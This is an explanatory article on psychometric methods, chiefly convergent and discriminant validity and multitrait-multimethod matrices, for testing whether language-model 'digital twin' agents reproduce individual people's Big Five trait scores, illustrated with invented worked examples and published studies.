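# Convergent and discriminant validity as tests of whether a simulated agent reproduces an individual's traits

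## What it means for an agent to reproduce a person's traits

A simulated agent of a person is a language model prompted or trained to respond as that person would. Social scientists build such agents to try out surveys and experiments without recruiting people each time, and firms have begun to sell them. The agents are useful for studying individuals only if their answers resemble those of the people they stand for. Psychologists have a long-established way to check claims of this kind. They test whether two measures of the same trait correlate (convergent evidence) and whether each correlates less strongly with traits it is not supposed to capture (discriminant evidence).

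### Traits and trait scores

A personality trait is a lasting tendency to act, think or feel in a certain way. John, Naumann and Soto (2008), in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, write that people think of a typical trait as stable, long-lasting and internally caused, and of a typical state as brief and externally caused. A tendency to anger easily is a trait, for example, while a moment of fury is a state.

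The most widely used set of traits is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 English terms from the dictionary that distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. Later researchers shortened the list, had people rate themselves and others on it, and used factor analysis to find groups of ratings that rise and fall together. John and colleagues recount that five broad groups kept reappearing. Extraverted people are talkative and assertive, agreeable people are cooperative and trustful, and conscientious people are orderly and dependable. Neuroticism is the opposite of being calm and hard to upset, and openness covers imagination and independence of mind. The traits are called "big" because each sums up many narrower characteristics, so an agent could match all five of someone's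 scores and still miss much of what distinguishes that person.

Researchers compute trait scores from questionnaire answers with simple arithmetic. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) of John and Srivastava (1999) has 44 statements, which respondents rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Eight statements concern extraversion, of which five indicate high extraversion, such as "is talkative", and three indicate low extraversion, such as "is reserved". The scorer reverses the answers to those three by subtracting each from 6.

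Suppose a respondent called Ines gives "is reserved" a 2. Disagreeing with this item indicates extraversion, so her answer is reversed to 6 − 2 = 4. She also gives "tends to be quiet" a 2, which becomes 4, and "is sometimes shy, inhibited" a 3, which stays 3. Her answers to the five remaining items are 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The eight numbers total 28, so her extraversion score is 28 / 8 = 3.5. Without the reversals, it would have been 3.0.

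The International Personality Item Pool, a public collection of questionnaire items, uses the same reversal, but its scores are sums, not averages. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* presents a newer inventory that relabels neuroticism as Negative Emotionality and openness as Open-Mindedness.

To compare two sets of scores, researchers mostly use the correlation coefficient, r. For paired scores x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ,

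r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

The correlation r between the agent's scores and the human scores runs from −1 through 0, where the two lists show no linear relation, to 1, where they rise and fall in exact proportion. The formula uses only each score's distance from its own list's average, and the overall size of those distances cancels out. If all of an agent's scores were shifted up by one point, or their spread were halved, r would not change. A correlation therefore measures how closely the two lists share a pattern, but not whether the agent's scores are at the right level or why the lists agree.

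### How an agent comes to fill in a questionnaire

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways of simulating respondents. A researcher can give the model a few background characteristics, such as age, gender and education, and ask how that type of person would respond. Or the researcher can give it one individual's earlier survey answers, interview transcripts and other personal information, and ask how that individual would respond. Many authors call this second kind of simulation a "digital twin".

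For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults, who each sat through an interview of about two hours and then completed several surveys, including the BFI. Each agent is a prompt to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The prompt first tells the model that it is simulating a specific real respondent and should answer "exactly as this person would". It then provides the person's interview transcript, their answers to other survey questions, both of these, a short self-description, or a few demographic facts. Up to four questions follow, with their answer options, and the model gives one answer to each. The researchers then reverse-score answers where needed and average them, as they would for a human.

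When Park and colleagues include a person's own BFI answers in the prompt, they leave out every item that measures the trait the agent is about to be asked about. Otherwise, an agent could infer how talkative Ines considers herself from her answer to "is outgoing, sociable", and the match would show little more than that the two items are similar.

Besides prompting, the same team fine-tuned an open model, adjusting its internal parameters on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers, and then asked it about people who were not in its training data. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used only prompting but gave the model a different kind of record, each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions (about 128,000 characters of text).

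A language model's scores on a personality questionnaire raise two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the test measures anything stable in the model itself. To study this, a researcher gives the model the questionnaire with no person in the prompt, rewords the items, repeats the test, and checks whether the scores stay steady and correlate with the model's other behavior. The second is whether an agent's scores match those of the person it represents. Here the researcher changes the person in the prompt and checks whether the scores change accordingly.

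Whether a model has a stable personality of its own is a separate question from whether its agents match particular people. A model with no steady personality might still predict a person well from an interview, and one with a very steady default might make a poor agent because that default would affect how it portrays everyone. Convergent and discriminant correlations between agents and the people they simulate measure only the match. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, warn against conflating the two questions. They advise treating a model's output as a prediction specific to that model, not as an interchangeable measure of human traits, whether a researcher is using the model to score human personality or to gauge the model's own.

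They also point out that an agent differs from a person even when the scores agree. A person has an age whether or not anyone asks about it, while an agent's age is a phrase in the prompt. The phrase "65 years old" may introduce assumptions about retirement, health or income that are false of the actual 65-year-old.

Even a perfect match would establish something fairly modest. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) makes this point about the earlier results of Park and colleagues, which it classes as fidelity on questionnaires and tasks, judged by recorded answers. It notes that nobody tested whether people close to the participants would mistake the agent for the person.

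### Construct validity

Nobody can observe extraversion directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed this problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and held that construct validity becomes an issue whenever no available criterion fully defines the quality a test is supposed to measure.

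Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary "test X", whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation needs no further interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But it isn't enough to show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add that test X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly correlates with social class, vocational aim or value-orientation. The near-zero correlations matter as much to the argument as the high ones, because they make the ambition interpretation hard to defend.

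Four years later, Campbell and Fiske (1959) named the two sorts of finding in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They wrote that validation is typically convergent, "a confirmation by independent measurement procedures". But a new measure also needs discriminant validation, because a test can fail by having "too high correlations with other tests from which it was intended to differ".

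A classic example of poor discriminant validity is a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with subtests of general mental ability at 0.29 to 0.48. The test therefore did not measure a separate social intelligence.

Campbell and Fiske insisted on independent measurement procedures because every test is what they called a "trait-method unit". Its score depends partly on the trait and partly on the procedure, such as the item format or the rater's habits. Two measures that share a procedure can agree for that reason alone. Campbell and Fiske therefore placed reliability and validity on one continuum, with reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait and validity as agreement between very different ones.

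Applied to agents, the scheme treats the person's own questionnaire and the agent as two methods of measuring the same traits, such as extraversion. Convergent correlations are between human and agent scores on the same trait. Discriminant correlations are between different traits, such as human extraversion and agent openness, and should be lower. How much a convergent correlation shows depends on what information the agent was given. The correlation is closer to a test of reliability if the agent was given the person's answers to a similar questionnaire, and closer to a test of validity if the agent was built from a life-story interview. Neither agent is fully independent of the questionnaire, because both rely on the person's self-description.

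The human score is also open to question. Cronbach and Meehl observed that a criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test it is used to check. Ines might answer differently in two weeks, or see herself as more outgoing than her friends do.

### Three correlations from one table

"The correlation between agents and humans" can refer to at least three different calculations. The invented scores below show how much their results can differ. Each cell gives the person's score first and the agent's second.

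| | Extraversion | Openness | Neuroticism | Profile correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 3.5 / 3.5 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 2.5 / 1.5 | 0.98 |
| Karim | 3.5 / 2.5 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 0.87 |
| Lena | 2.5 / 3.5 | 4.5 / 3.5 | 1.5 / 2.5 | 0.76 |
| Piotr | 2.5 / 2.5 | 3.5 / 4.5 | 2.5 / 2.5 | 1.00 |
| **Across-person correlation** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | |

An across-person correlation pairs each human score in one column with the agent's score. It shows whether more extraverted people have more extraverted agents. Here they do not. One of the two more extraverted people has a high-scoring agent and the other has a low-scoring agent, and the same is true of the two less extraverted people.

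A profile correlation compares the person's and the agent's scores across the traits in one row. It shows whether the agent is high and low on the same traits as that person. The four correlations average 0.90, but they are high largely because everyone in the table, human or agent, scores lower on neuroticism than on openness.

A pooled correlation throws all twelve pairs into one list. Here it comes to 0.73, a blend of the other two that reveals neither.

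The agents in the table also match every group average exactly (3 for extraversion, 4 for openness, 2 for neuroticism), and their scores are exactly as spread out as the human ones. A researcher who only wanted to know the average or variety of this population would get the right answer from the agents. Correlations don't test for this kind of match, so Peng and colleagues measure it with the gap between the human and agent averages and the ratio of their standard deviations. Neither measure requires matching each agent to its own person, so good results on both support claims about groups but don't show whether Karim's agent resembles Karim.

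The across-person correlation is the relevant one for claims about individuals, because an agent cannot raise it by knowing how people in general answer. A profile correlation supports the weaker claim that the agent reproduces the shape of a person's scores, including any part of that shape that nearly everyone shares. For the Big Five, it is also calculated from only five pairs of scores, so r has to exceed about 0.88 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Researchers therefore average it over many people. A pooled correlation supports no claim about individuals until researchers separate its parts.

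The labels in the literature can mislead readers. Park and colleagues call the calculation for each participant "individual-level" and the one for each question or trait "construct-level", but the construct-level calculation is the one that bears on whether agents tell individuals apart. Zhang and Ma call the corresponding correlations "participant-profile" and "item-level", and in their Big Five data the participant-profile correlations were higher whatever information the agents received. Peng and colleagues, who found an average across-person correlation of about 0.20 over 164 outcomes, caution that the much higher figure from Park and colleagues came from correlating across questions within each participant.

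None of these correlations measures whether an agent's scores are at the right level. Piotr's profile correlation is a perfect 1.00 although his agent's openness is a full point too high. In real data from the study by Park and colleagues, agents built from interviews and agents built from surveys had nearly equal profile correlations on the Big Five, 0.83 and 0.82, but the interview agents missed the participants' scores by 0.57 points on average and the survey agents by 0.49. An across-person correlation also describes a whole sample, so even if it shows that agents put people in roughly the right order on extraversion, Ines's own agent may still misplace her.

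## The matrix of human and agent scores, and how to read it

A convergent correlation of 0.50 for extraversion is much weaker evidence that the agents capture extraversion if their extraversion scores correlate nearly as well with how agreeable or calm people are. To judge a convergent correlation, a researcher therefore needs to compare it with correlations between different traits. Campbell and Fiske proposed putting all of these correlations into one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Its rows and columns list the same scores, one for each combination of a trait and a method, and each cell holds the correlation across people between two of those scores.

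The invented matrix below covers 200 people and three traits: extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability (neuroticism reverse-scored, so that a high score is flattering on all three). The two methods are the person's own questionnaire and the agent. Two teams each built agents for all 200 people. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for one team's agents ("Agent A") and the second is for the other's ("Agent B"). The upper half is empty because it would repeat the lower.

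| | Human extraversion | Human agreeableness | Human stability | Agent extraversion | Agent agreeableness | Agent stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extraversion | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Human agreeableness | 0.15 | (0.80) | | | | |
| Human stability | 0.30 | 0.30 | (0.80) | | | |
| Agent extraversion | **0.50 / 0.50** | 0.07 / 0.40 | 0.16 / 0.49 | (0.95) | | |
| Agent agreeableness | 0.08 / 0.46 | **0.45 / 0.45** | 0.12 / 0.47 | 0.20 / 0.85 | (0.95) | |
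| Agent stability | 0.15 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.41 | **0.55 / 0.55** | 0.35 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.85 | (0.95) |

### The cells and the criteria

The matrix has four kinds of cell. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which show how consistently one method measures one trait. The bold numbers are the convergent correlations, which compare the same trait across different methods. Campbell and Fiske call this line of cells the validity diagonal. They call the six cells around it heterotrait-heteromethod, because these pair different traits and different methods, such as human extraversion with agent stability. The remaining cells are heterotrait-monomethod, meaning they pair different traits within one method. They form two triangles, one for the humans at the top left and one for the agents at the bottom right.

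Campbell and Fiske set out four criteria for reading such a table:

1. The convergent correlations should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each convergent correlation should be higher than the cells in its own row and column that pair different traits and different methods. Human extraversion should correlate better with agent extraversion than with agent stability.
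3. Each convergent correlation should also be higher than the correlations between different traits within one method. Agent extraversion should go with human extraversion more closely than with agent stability.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern throughout. If stability goes with both other traits among the humans, while extraversion and agreeableness barely go together, the agents should show the same.

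Only the significance and size of the convergent correlations count as convergent evidence, and the other three criteria concern discriminant evidence. Campbell and Fiske thought the comparison within rows and columns was so minimal a requirement that it hardly needed stating, but they found that published tests often failed it. They expected most tests to fail the comparison with different traits measured by the same method, because answers from one source tend to resemble each other whatever they are about.

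### An agent with one impression of each person

The two agents have the same convergent correlations (0.50, 0.45 and 0.55), shown in bold on the diagonal. Anyone judging the agents by these correlations alone would have to rate them equally.

The two agents differ in the rest of the matrix. Agent A's extraversion scores correlate 0.50 with people's extraversion but only 0.07 with their agreeableness and 0.16 with their stability. The six correlations between an agent's scores on one trait and people's scores on a different trait average 0.12 for Agent A and 0.45 for Agent B. Agent B's agreeableness scores even correlate slightly more strongly with people's extraversion (0.46) and stability (0.47) than with their agreeableness (0.45). Agent B's scores on the three traits also correlate 0.85 with one another, so its extraversion score for Karim predicts its agreeableness and stability scores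 for him fairly well. In effect, all three of Agent B's scores reflect one general impression of each person, favourable or unfavourable.

A single impression can do this well because human traits are correlated. Suppose an agent were given only the average of a person's three standardised scores and reported that number for every trait. Based on the human correlations in the table, its convergent correlations would be 0.68 for extraversion, 0.68 for agreeableness and 0.75 for stability. All three are higher than both agents' values on the diagonal, even though this agent could not distinguish one trait from another.

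The problem appears when someone uses the agents to distinguish an outgoing worrier from a calm introvert. This distinction can be measured by subtracting standardised stability from standardised extraversion for each person, and doing the same for the agents. Agent A's differences correlate 0.55 with the human ones, and Agent B's only 0.14.

Agent B easily passes the test of significance. It also passes ten of the twelve row-and-column comparisons, but one of them by only 0.01, so a simple count of passes would overstate how well it does. Only the comparison with its own triangle is decisive, and Agent B fails it, because the 0.85 in that triangle exceeds every convergent correlation by at least 0.30.

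Human raters make the same mistake, which psychologists call the halo effect. Campbell and Fiske recall that E. L. Thorndike was suspicious in 1920 when ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voice quality. They also reprint 1934 data in which schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The four ratings correlated 0.63 to 0.78 with one another, but only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same traits.

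Language models produce a similar pattern on real surveys. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, gave models eleven background facts about each of 100 Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions on work and organisational change. The average correlation between two items was 0.22 in the full human sample of 263 and 0.36 in the median of 47 text-generating models. The largest dimension accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' answers and 28% in the human answers. The survey used work scales rather than the Big Five, and the models had only eleven facts about each person, so these figures don't show how an interview-based agent would behave.

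In the same study, fourteen "decision models", which return a probability for each point of the rating scale and no text, had an average inter-item correlation close to the human level, with a median of 0.28. But when the researchers calculated the expected score from each set of probabilities, one dimension accounted for 52% to 85% of the variance. The background facts had set a general level for each respondent and added little that was specific to any subscale. An agent much like B can therefore have an average correlation close to the human level.

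Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) also found high convergence with poor discrimination in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. They had models play 75 public figures and fictional characters, and measured six narrow traits of each persona by questionnaire, by choices in short scenarios and by free-text answers. Across 360 tests, the convergent correlations averaged 0.73, and 99% were significantly above zero. Only 79% of the tests passed the row-and-column comparison, 71% passed the comparison within methods, and 68% passed both and had a significant convergent correlation. Failures clustered by trait, with emotional volatility and respectfulness passing every time and creative imagination passing the two discriminant comparisons in 33% and 18% of its tests. All three methods ran on the same model and no human filled in a questionnaire,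 so the study measures whether a simulated persona is consistent, not whether it resembles a real person.

### The target is the human matrix

Human traits are correlated, so lower correlations between an agent's different traits are not always better. *The General Factor of Personality* (2010) pooled 212 samples with 144,117 people to study how the Big Five correlate, and found support for broader factors above the five. *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness* reports that, in a sample of 884 people, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated positively with one another and negatively with neuroticism. An agent that copied everyone's scores perfectly would reproduce these correlations, so a researcher who expected zeros would wrongly penalize it.

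The same reasoning gives an expected value for each cell that pairs different traits and different methods. Suppose an agent's extraversion scores have a convergent correlation of 0.50, and its errors are unrelated to the person's other traits. Human extraversion and stability correlate 0.30, so the agent's extraversion should correlate 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 with human stability, purely because extraverted people tend to be stable. Agent A's correlation is 0.16. Across all six cells, the expected average is 0.13 and Agent A's is 0.12, so a halo effect isn't needed to explain its correlations with people's other traits.

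Zhang and Ma also ask whether the digital twins reproduce the relations found in humans between a test's scores and other measures. They call these relations the test's "nomothetic span."

The human matrix also contains method variance. *Toward an explanation of cultural differences in subjective well-being* separates a halo factor from people's Big Five self-ratings, on the view that the traits correlate partly because of how favourably people see themselves. *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* reports that more neutrally worded items lower the correlations between traits. An agent that matches the human matrix has therefore matched how people describe themselves, including their bias in their own favour. This is the right goal for an agent meant to answer as the person would, but not for one meant to describe the person more accurately than the questionnaire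 does.

An agent's scores can also match the human triangle without containing any information about the individual participants. If a model invented a plausible stranger for each participant, the strangers' traits would correlate with one another as human traits do, but every convergent correlation would be about zero. The same effect may partly explain why Agent A's triangle resembles the human one. If its errors were unrelated, its extraversion and stability scores would correlate only about 0.08 (0.50 × 0.55 × 0.30), but they correlate 0.35. Either a mild halo or general knowledge of which traits go together could explain the difference, and the matrix doesn't show which.

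*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a profile-similarity index, which is the correlation between one method's list of trait correlations and the other's. For Agent A and the humans it is 0.94, though this is based on only three pairs of numbers (the Big Five would give ten). The index ignores how high the correlations are overall, so Agent B would score a perfect 1.00 if its three correlations were 0.83, 0.86 and 0.86 instead of all being 0.85. Marsh and colleagues therefore add a fifth guideline, that the average correlation among traits should also be similar across methods. Here the averages are 0.25 for the humans, 0.28 for Agent A and 0.85 for Agent B.

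### What fixed cut-offs do with the example

Researchers often want a single threshold for the gap between convergent and discriminant correlations. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) compared two questionnaires answered by the same model and required an average gap of 0.40. By that threshold, Agent B clearly fails, with a gap of 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05, and Agent A also fails, with a gap of 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38.

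Agent A has no obvious fault. As the calculation above showed, an agent with a convergent correlation of 0.50 and no halo would have discriminant correlations of about 0.13 with these human traits, a gap of about 0.37. It would need convergent correlations of about 0.53 for the gap to clear 0.40. For an agent without halo, the rule therefore requires higher convergence, and the more the human traits overlap, the higher the convergence it requires. A minimum for the convergent correlation alone is worse, because it cannot separate Agent A from Agent B. It is more informative to report the gap, its margin of error, and the gap expected from the human correlations.

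### Correcting for unreliability

Noisy scores cannot correlate perfectly with anything, even with a flawless measure of the same trait. The standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without the noise, by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For extraversion in the example,

0.50 / √(0.80 × 0.95) = 0.57.

The reliabilities here are values of Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items of a scale agree. For k items with an average correlation of r̄, in its standardised form,

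α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄).

An alpha of about 0.80 is normal for people. *Regional Personality Differences in Great Britain* found values from 0.77 to 0.86 for the 44-item Big Five Inventory in a sample of 386,375 people. On an eight-item scale, an alpha of 0.80 implies an average correlation of about 0.33 between items, while the agents' alpha of 0.95 implies about 0.70.

The correction treats that 0.95 as nearly free of error. But an agent's items can agree because it gives the same answer to all of them, based on a stereotype or a general impression. This error is consistent across items, so alpha counts it as signal and the correction leaves it in. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's earlier audit of 37 models, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), therefore scores an agent's alpha by its distance from the human value rather than by its size. The audit links inflated alphas to answers that use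 too little of the scale. However, a narrow range lowers reliability if nothing else changes, as Campbell and Fiske pointed out, whereas alpha rises when items vary together.

Agents aren't always this uniform. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found average alphas of 0.79 to 0.86 for the Big Five when eleven models answered as assigned personas, compared with 0.79 to 0.88 in humans. Researchers therefore have to measure an agent's consistency each time rather than assume it is too high.

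A more consistent agent also gains less from the correction. If the agent's alpha were 0.80 instead of 0.95, the same observed correlation of 0.50 would become 0.625. A researcher who compares two agents after correction may therefore rank the noisier one higher. To judge how useful an agent is as it stands, it makes more sense to correct only for noise in the human scores (0.50 / √0.80 = 0.56), since the agent's noise remains in the scores people will use.

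Alpha measures only one kind of reliability. A model's answers may be consistent within one questionnaire but change when someone runs the same prompt again. In the 37-model audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė repeated the questionnaire 20 times for 30 profiles, and the repeatability of the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 across models, with a median of 0.87. A corrected correlation means little unless researchers report which kind of reliability they used to correct it.

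The correction multiplies every cell between human and agent by the same factor, about 1.15. Agent A's gap therefore grows from 0.38 to 0.44, which meets the 0.40 rule it failed in the last section. Agent B's gap grows only to 0.06.

A related statistic, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, compares correlations between items within a single method. It is the average correlation between items of two different traits, divided by the average correlation between items of the same trait (the geometric mean of the two traits' averages). A ratio near 1 means that items of different traits correlate about as strongly as items of the same trait. For extraversion and stability, with eight items each, the ratio is 0.38 in the humans, 0.37 in Agent A and 0.89 in Agent B. The usual upper limits are 0.85 and 0.90, so Agent B exceeds the stricter limit but falls just within the looser one.

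Like alpha, the ratio can improve when an agent's answers become more consistent, even if they are no more accurate about anyone. Agent B's items correlate about 0.70 within a trait and 0.63 between traits. If the correlation within traits rose to 0.80 and nothing else changed, the ratio would fall to 0.79, below both limits. The ratio also can't show whether an agent matches its person, because it uses only one method's answers.

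### How certain the comparisons are

With 200 people, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.39 to 0.60. But most of the criteria compare two correlations that come from the same people and often share a variable, so the usual test for independent samples is wrong. When the two correlations rise and fall together from sample to sample, their difference varies less than you would expect from their separate margins of error.

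Agent B's extraversion scores correlate 0.50 with human extraversion, and its stability scores correlate 0.47 with human extraversion. If the two correlations came from separate samples, the standard error of their difference would be 0.076. Because Agent B's extraversion and stability scores are nearly the same, the correct standard error is 0.034, assuming normally distributed scores. Even with this smaller standard error, the difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. For Agent A, the corresponding difference is 0.35, with a standard error of 0.073.

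Averaging over the matrix gives a sharper test. Agent A's gap of 0.38 has a standard error of about 0.037 and an interval from 0.31 to 0.45, so we cannot conclude that it falls short of 0.40. Agent B's gap of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.017, so it is significantly greater than zero. Agent B's scores therefore contain some information specific to each trait, but too little to be of much use, so a significance test alone would be misleading.

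Resampling by person avoids most of the formulas. The researcher randomly draws 200 people with replacement from the original 200, keeps each person's scores together with their agent's, recalculates the matrix, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives an interval for any quantity, including the gap. The researcher must resample people rather than individual answers because the 8,800 answers from 200 people responding to 44 items are not independent, and treating them as independent would make the intervals far too narrow. Zhang and colleagues resample whole personas for this reason, since a single persona supplied up to 20 rows of some analyses.

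A comparison of two agents should use the same resample of respondents for both, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė do with their models. They also noticed that drawing with replacement duplicates respondents, which lowers the similarity scores by an amount that depends on the model. They therefore keep the original estimates and use the resamples only for the standard errors.

None of these methods works with very small samples. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) correlated two questionnaires across 25 language models instead of people. The largest of its 25 correlations was 0.53, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests.

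### Latent-variable models of the matrix

Campbell and Fiske read their tables by eye. Later researchers wanted to estimate how much of each score comes from the trait and how much from the method, and wrote each score as a sum:

score = a × trait + b × method + error.

The trait and the method are latent variables, which the model estimates from the correlations because they can't be observed directly. In the best-known version, traits may correlate with one another, and so may methods. For Agent B, such a model should attribute most of the variance to an agent factor common to all three scales.

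Marsh and colleagues report that the model frequently fails to reach a solution or returns impossible results such as negative variances, even on data simulated to fit it. They find no consensus on which simpler version to use instead. In the example, the model has 22 unknowns, but three traits and two methods give only 21 numbers to estimate them from (six variances and fifteen correlations). One simpler version drops the method factor for one of the two methods, which leaves 18 unknowns. Dropping the questionnaire's factor suits agents fairly well, because the person's answers are the natural standard and the agent's departures from them need explaining. But the model then no longer treats the two methods alike, and any halo in the human answers counts as part of the trait.

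An agent like B can itself cause the breakdown. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) tried to fit the Big Five structure to answers GPT-4 gave while playing personas built from real people's background details. The estimation failed, most likely because the latent traits covaried too strongly.

Marsh and colleagues propose a middle way between these approaches. They use the several items for each trait under each method to estimate a latent variable, which removes random error. They then apply the original criteria to the correlations among these variables, with a formal test for each criterion. They demonstrate the method on 18,047 school students, using school subjects as the methods. The average convergent correlation was 0.43, which was 0.28 higher than the correlations between different traits in different subjects but only 0.04 higher than those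 between different traits in the same subject. For agents, this approach would have the same problem as alpha, because it also counts any error shared by all the items of a scale as part of the latent variable.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, reject this kind of test for agents altogether. They argue that factor models are so strict that human samples from different countries often fail them, and that a weak simulation and a much better one would both fail. They extend this objection to measures of construct validity in general, and prefer to compare how traits change with age in simulated and real populations. The objection is strong against pass-or-fail tests of model fit but much weaker against the matrix, whose cells hold graded values that would show an improvement from Agent B to Agent A. An age curve describes a population, so the simulated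 curve could match the real one perfectly even if no agent resembled the person it simulates.

### Level and spread

Every statistic so far is a correlation or comes from correlations, and so ignores the level and spread of an agent's scores. The concordance correlation coefficient, which Lin published in 1989, takes both into account. For human scores with average x̄ and standard deviation sₓ, and agent scores with average ȳ and standard deviation s_y,

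concordance = 2·r·sₓ·s_y / (sₓ² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²).

The concordance equals the correlation, r, if the human and agent scores have equal averages and equal standard deviations, and is closer to zero otherwise. Suppose people's extraversion averages 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and Agent A's scores average 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The correlation is still 0.50, but the concordance is 0.32 / 0.96 = 0.33.

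Zhang and colleagues report both coefficients. For their public figures and characters, the personas' free-text answers had a correlation of 0.71 and a concordance of 0.59 with the questionnaire. For personas built from one set of anonymous chats, the correlation was 0.59 and the concordance was 0.42. Which method of building personas scored best also depended on the coefficient, and in one comparison the two rankings were unrelated.

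A low concordance doesn't show whether the level, the spread or the ordering is at fault, so researchers should report the averages and standard deviations as well. Concordance can also rise while predictions of individuals get worse. If the agent's average in the example is corrected to match the human average of 3.2, the agent, with its narrow spread of 0.4, has a concordance of 0.40 and a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.69 points. Widening the spread to the human 0.8 while the correlation stays at 0.50 raises the concordance to 0.50, but it also raises the error to 0.80 points. The narrower spread is therefore better for predicting individuals, and the wider one is better for simulating a realistic population.

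### Comparing each agent with the wrong person

Discriminant evidence usually means that an agent's extraversion score matches the person's extraversion better than it matches their other traits. The mismatched-person check makes the same comparison across people. A researcher scores each agent against its own person's answers and against other people's, to see, for example, whether Ines's agent matches Ines better than it matches Karim, Lena or Piotr.

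The four invented people from the previous section show why this is worth doing. Their profile correlations with their own agents averaged 0.90, although the across-person correlation was zero for every trait. Pairing each person with the other three agents gives an average of 0.85, so agents built for somebody else fit nearly as well. If a researcher picks the agent with the most similar profile for each person, only Piotr gets his own, and one correct match in four is what chance would give. Ines's profile, for example, fits Karim's agent perfectly.

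To test this in a larger sample, the researcher shuffles the agents among the people many times and counts how often a random pairing does as well as the true one. Zhang and colleagues did so 10,000 times, matching each persona's behaviour to the self-descriptions of all 75 personas. Matching by scenario answers identified the right persona 15% of the time, against about 1% by chance. Counting only exact hits discards information, because a true match ranked second counts as a miss. For the free-text answers, the number of exact hits was significant in 16 of 20 conditions, while the average rank of the true match was significant in all 20.

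Comparing agents with the wrong people is most useful for profile and pooled correlations, which can be high simply because an agent gives typical answers. An across-person correlation falls to about zero anyway when the agents are shuffled, so there the comparison only tests whether the convergent correlation is greater than zero. The test is harder when the wrong people resemble the right one. An agent given only the facts that Ines is 30 and a teacher will fit her better than it fits a retired farmer. Comparing her agent with other teachers her age shows whether it captures anything about her beyond those facts.

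An agent can pass this check and still fail the comparison between traits. Agent B's general impression differs from person to person and correlates about 0.5 with each trait, so matching people to their agents by the level of the scores would work better than chance. But the scores would not show whether Ines is more outgoing than she is calm.

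## How shared scale structure inflates the correlation

Agent B in the previous section represented traits poorly, but its answers differed from person to person. An agent whose answers don't depend on the person at all can still correlate well with a group of people, provided its answers rise and fall from question to question as human answers do. Most people agree more with "is helpful" than with "starts quarrels", so an agent that does the same will match most people to some extent.

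### An agent that returns the average answer

Write person p's answer to question i as a sum of two parts:

human answer = mᵢ + dₚᵢ.

Here mᵢ is the item mean, the average human answer to question i, and dₚᵢ is the person's deviation from it. Now take an agent that returns the same item mean plus noise unrelated to the person:

agent's answer = mᵢ + eₚᵢ.

Pool all the pairs of answers, from every person and every question, into one list. Let V_m be the variance of the item means, V_d the variance of the human deviations and V_e the variance of the agent's noise. The human answers then have variance V_m + V_d and the agent's have V_m + V_e. The item mean is the only part the two lists share, so their covariance is V_m, and

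pooled r = V_m / √((V_m + V_d)(V_m + V_e)).

With variances of 1, 1 and 0.25, this comes to 1 / √2.5 = 0.63, although the agent has no information about any of the people. Shuffling the agents among the people would not change it. The across-person correlation, however, is zero apart from chance, because mᵢ is constant within a single question and drops out, leaving only d and e, which are unrelated.

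Without the noise, the agent gives everyone the same answer to a given question, and the pooled correlation rises to 1 / √2 = 0.71. The across-person correlation is undefined because the agent's answers to each question have no variance, which makes r zero divided by zero.

The four invented people from the first section fit the same formula. Their trait averages of 3, 4 and 2 have a variance of 0.67, and the deviations have a variance of 0.25 for both people and agents. The pooled correlation is therefore 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.25) = 0.73, as calculated there. If every agent had returned 3, 4 and 2, the correlation would have been 0.85.

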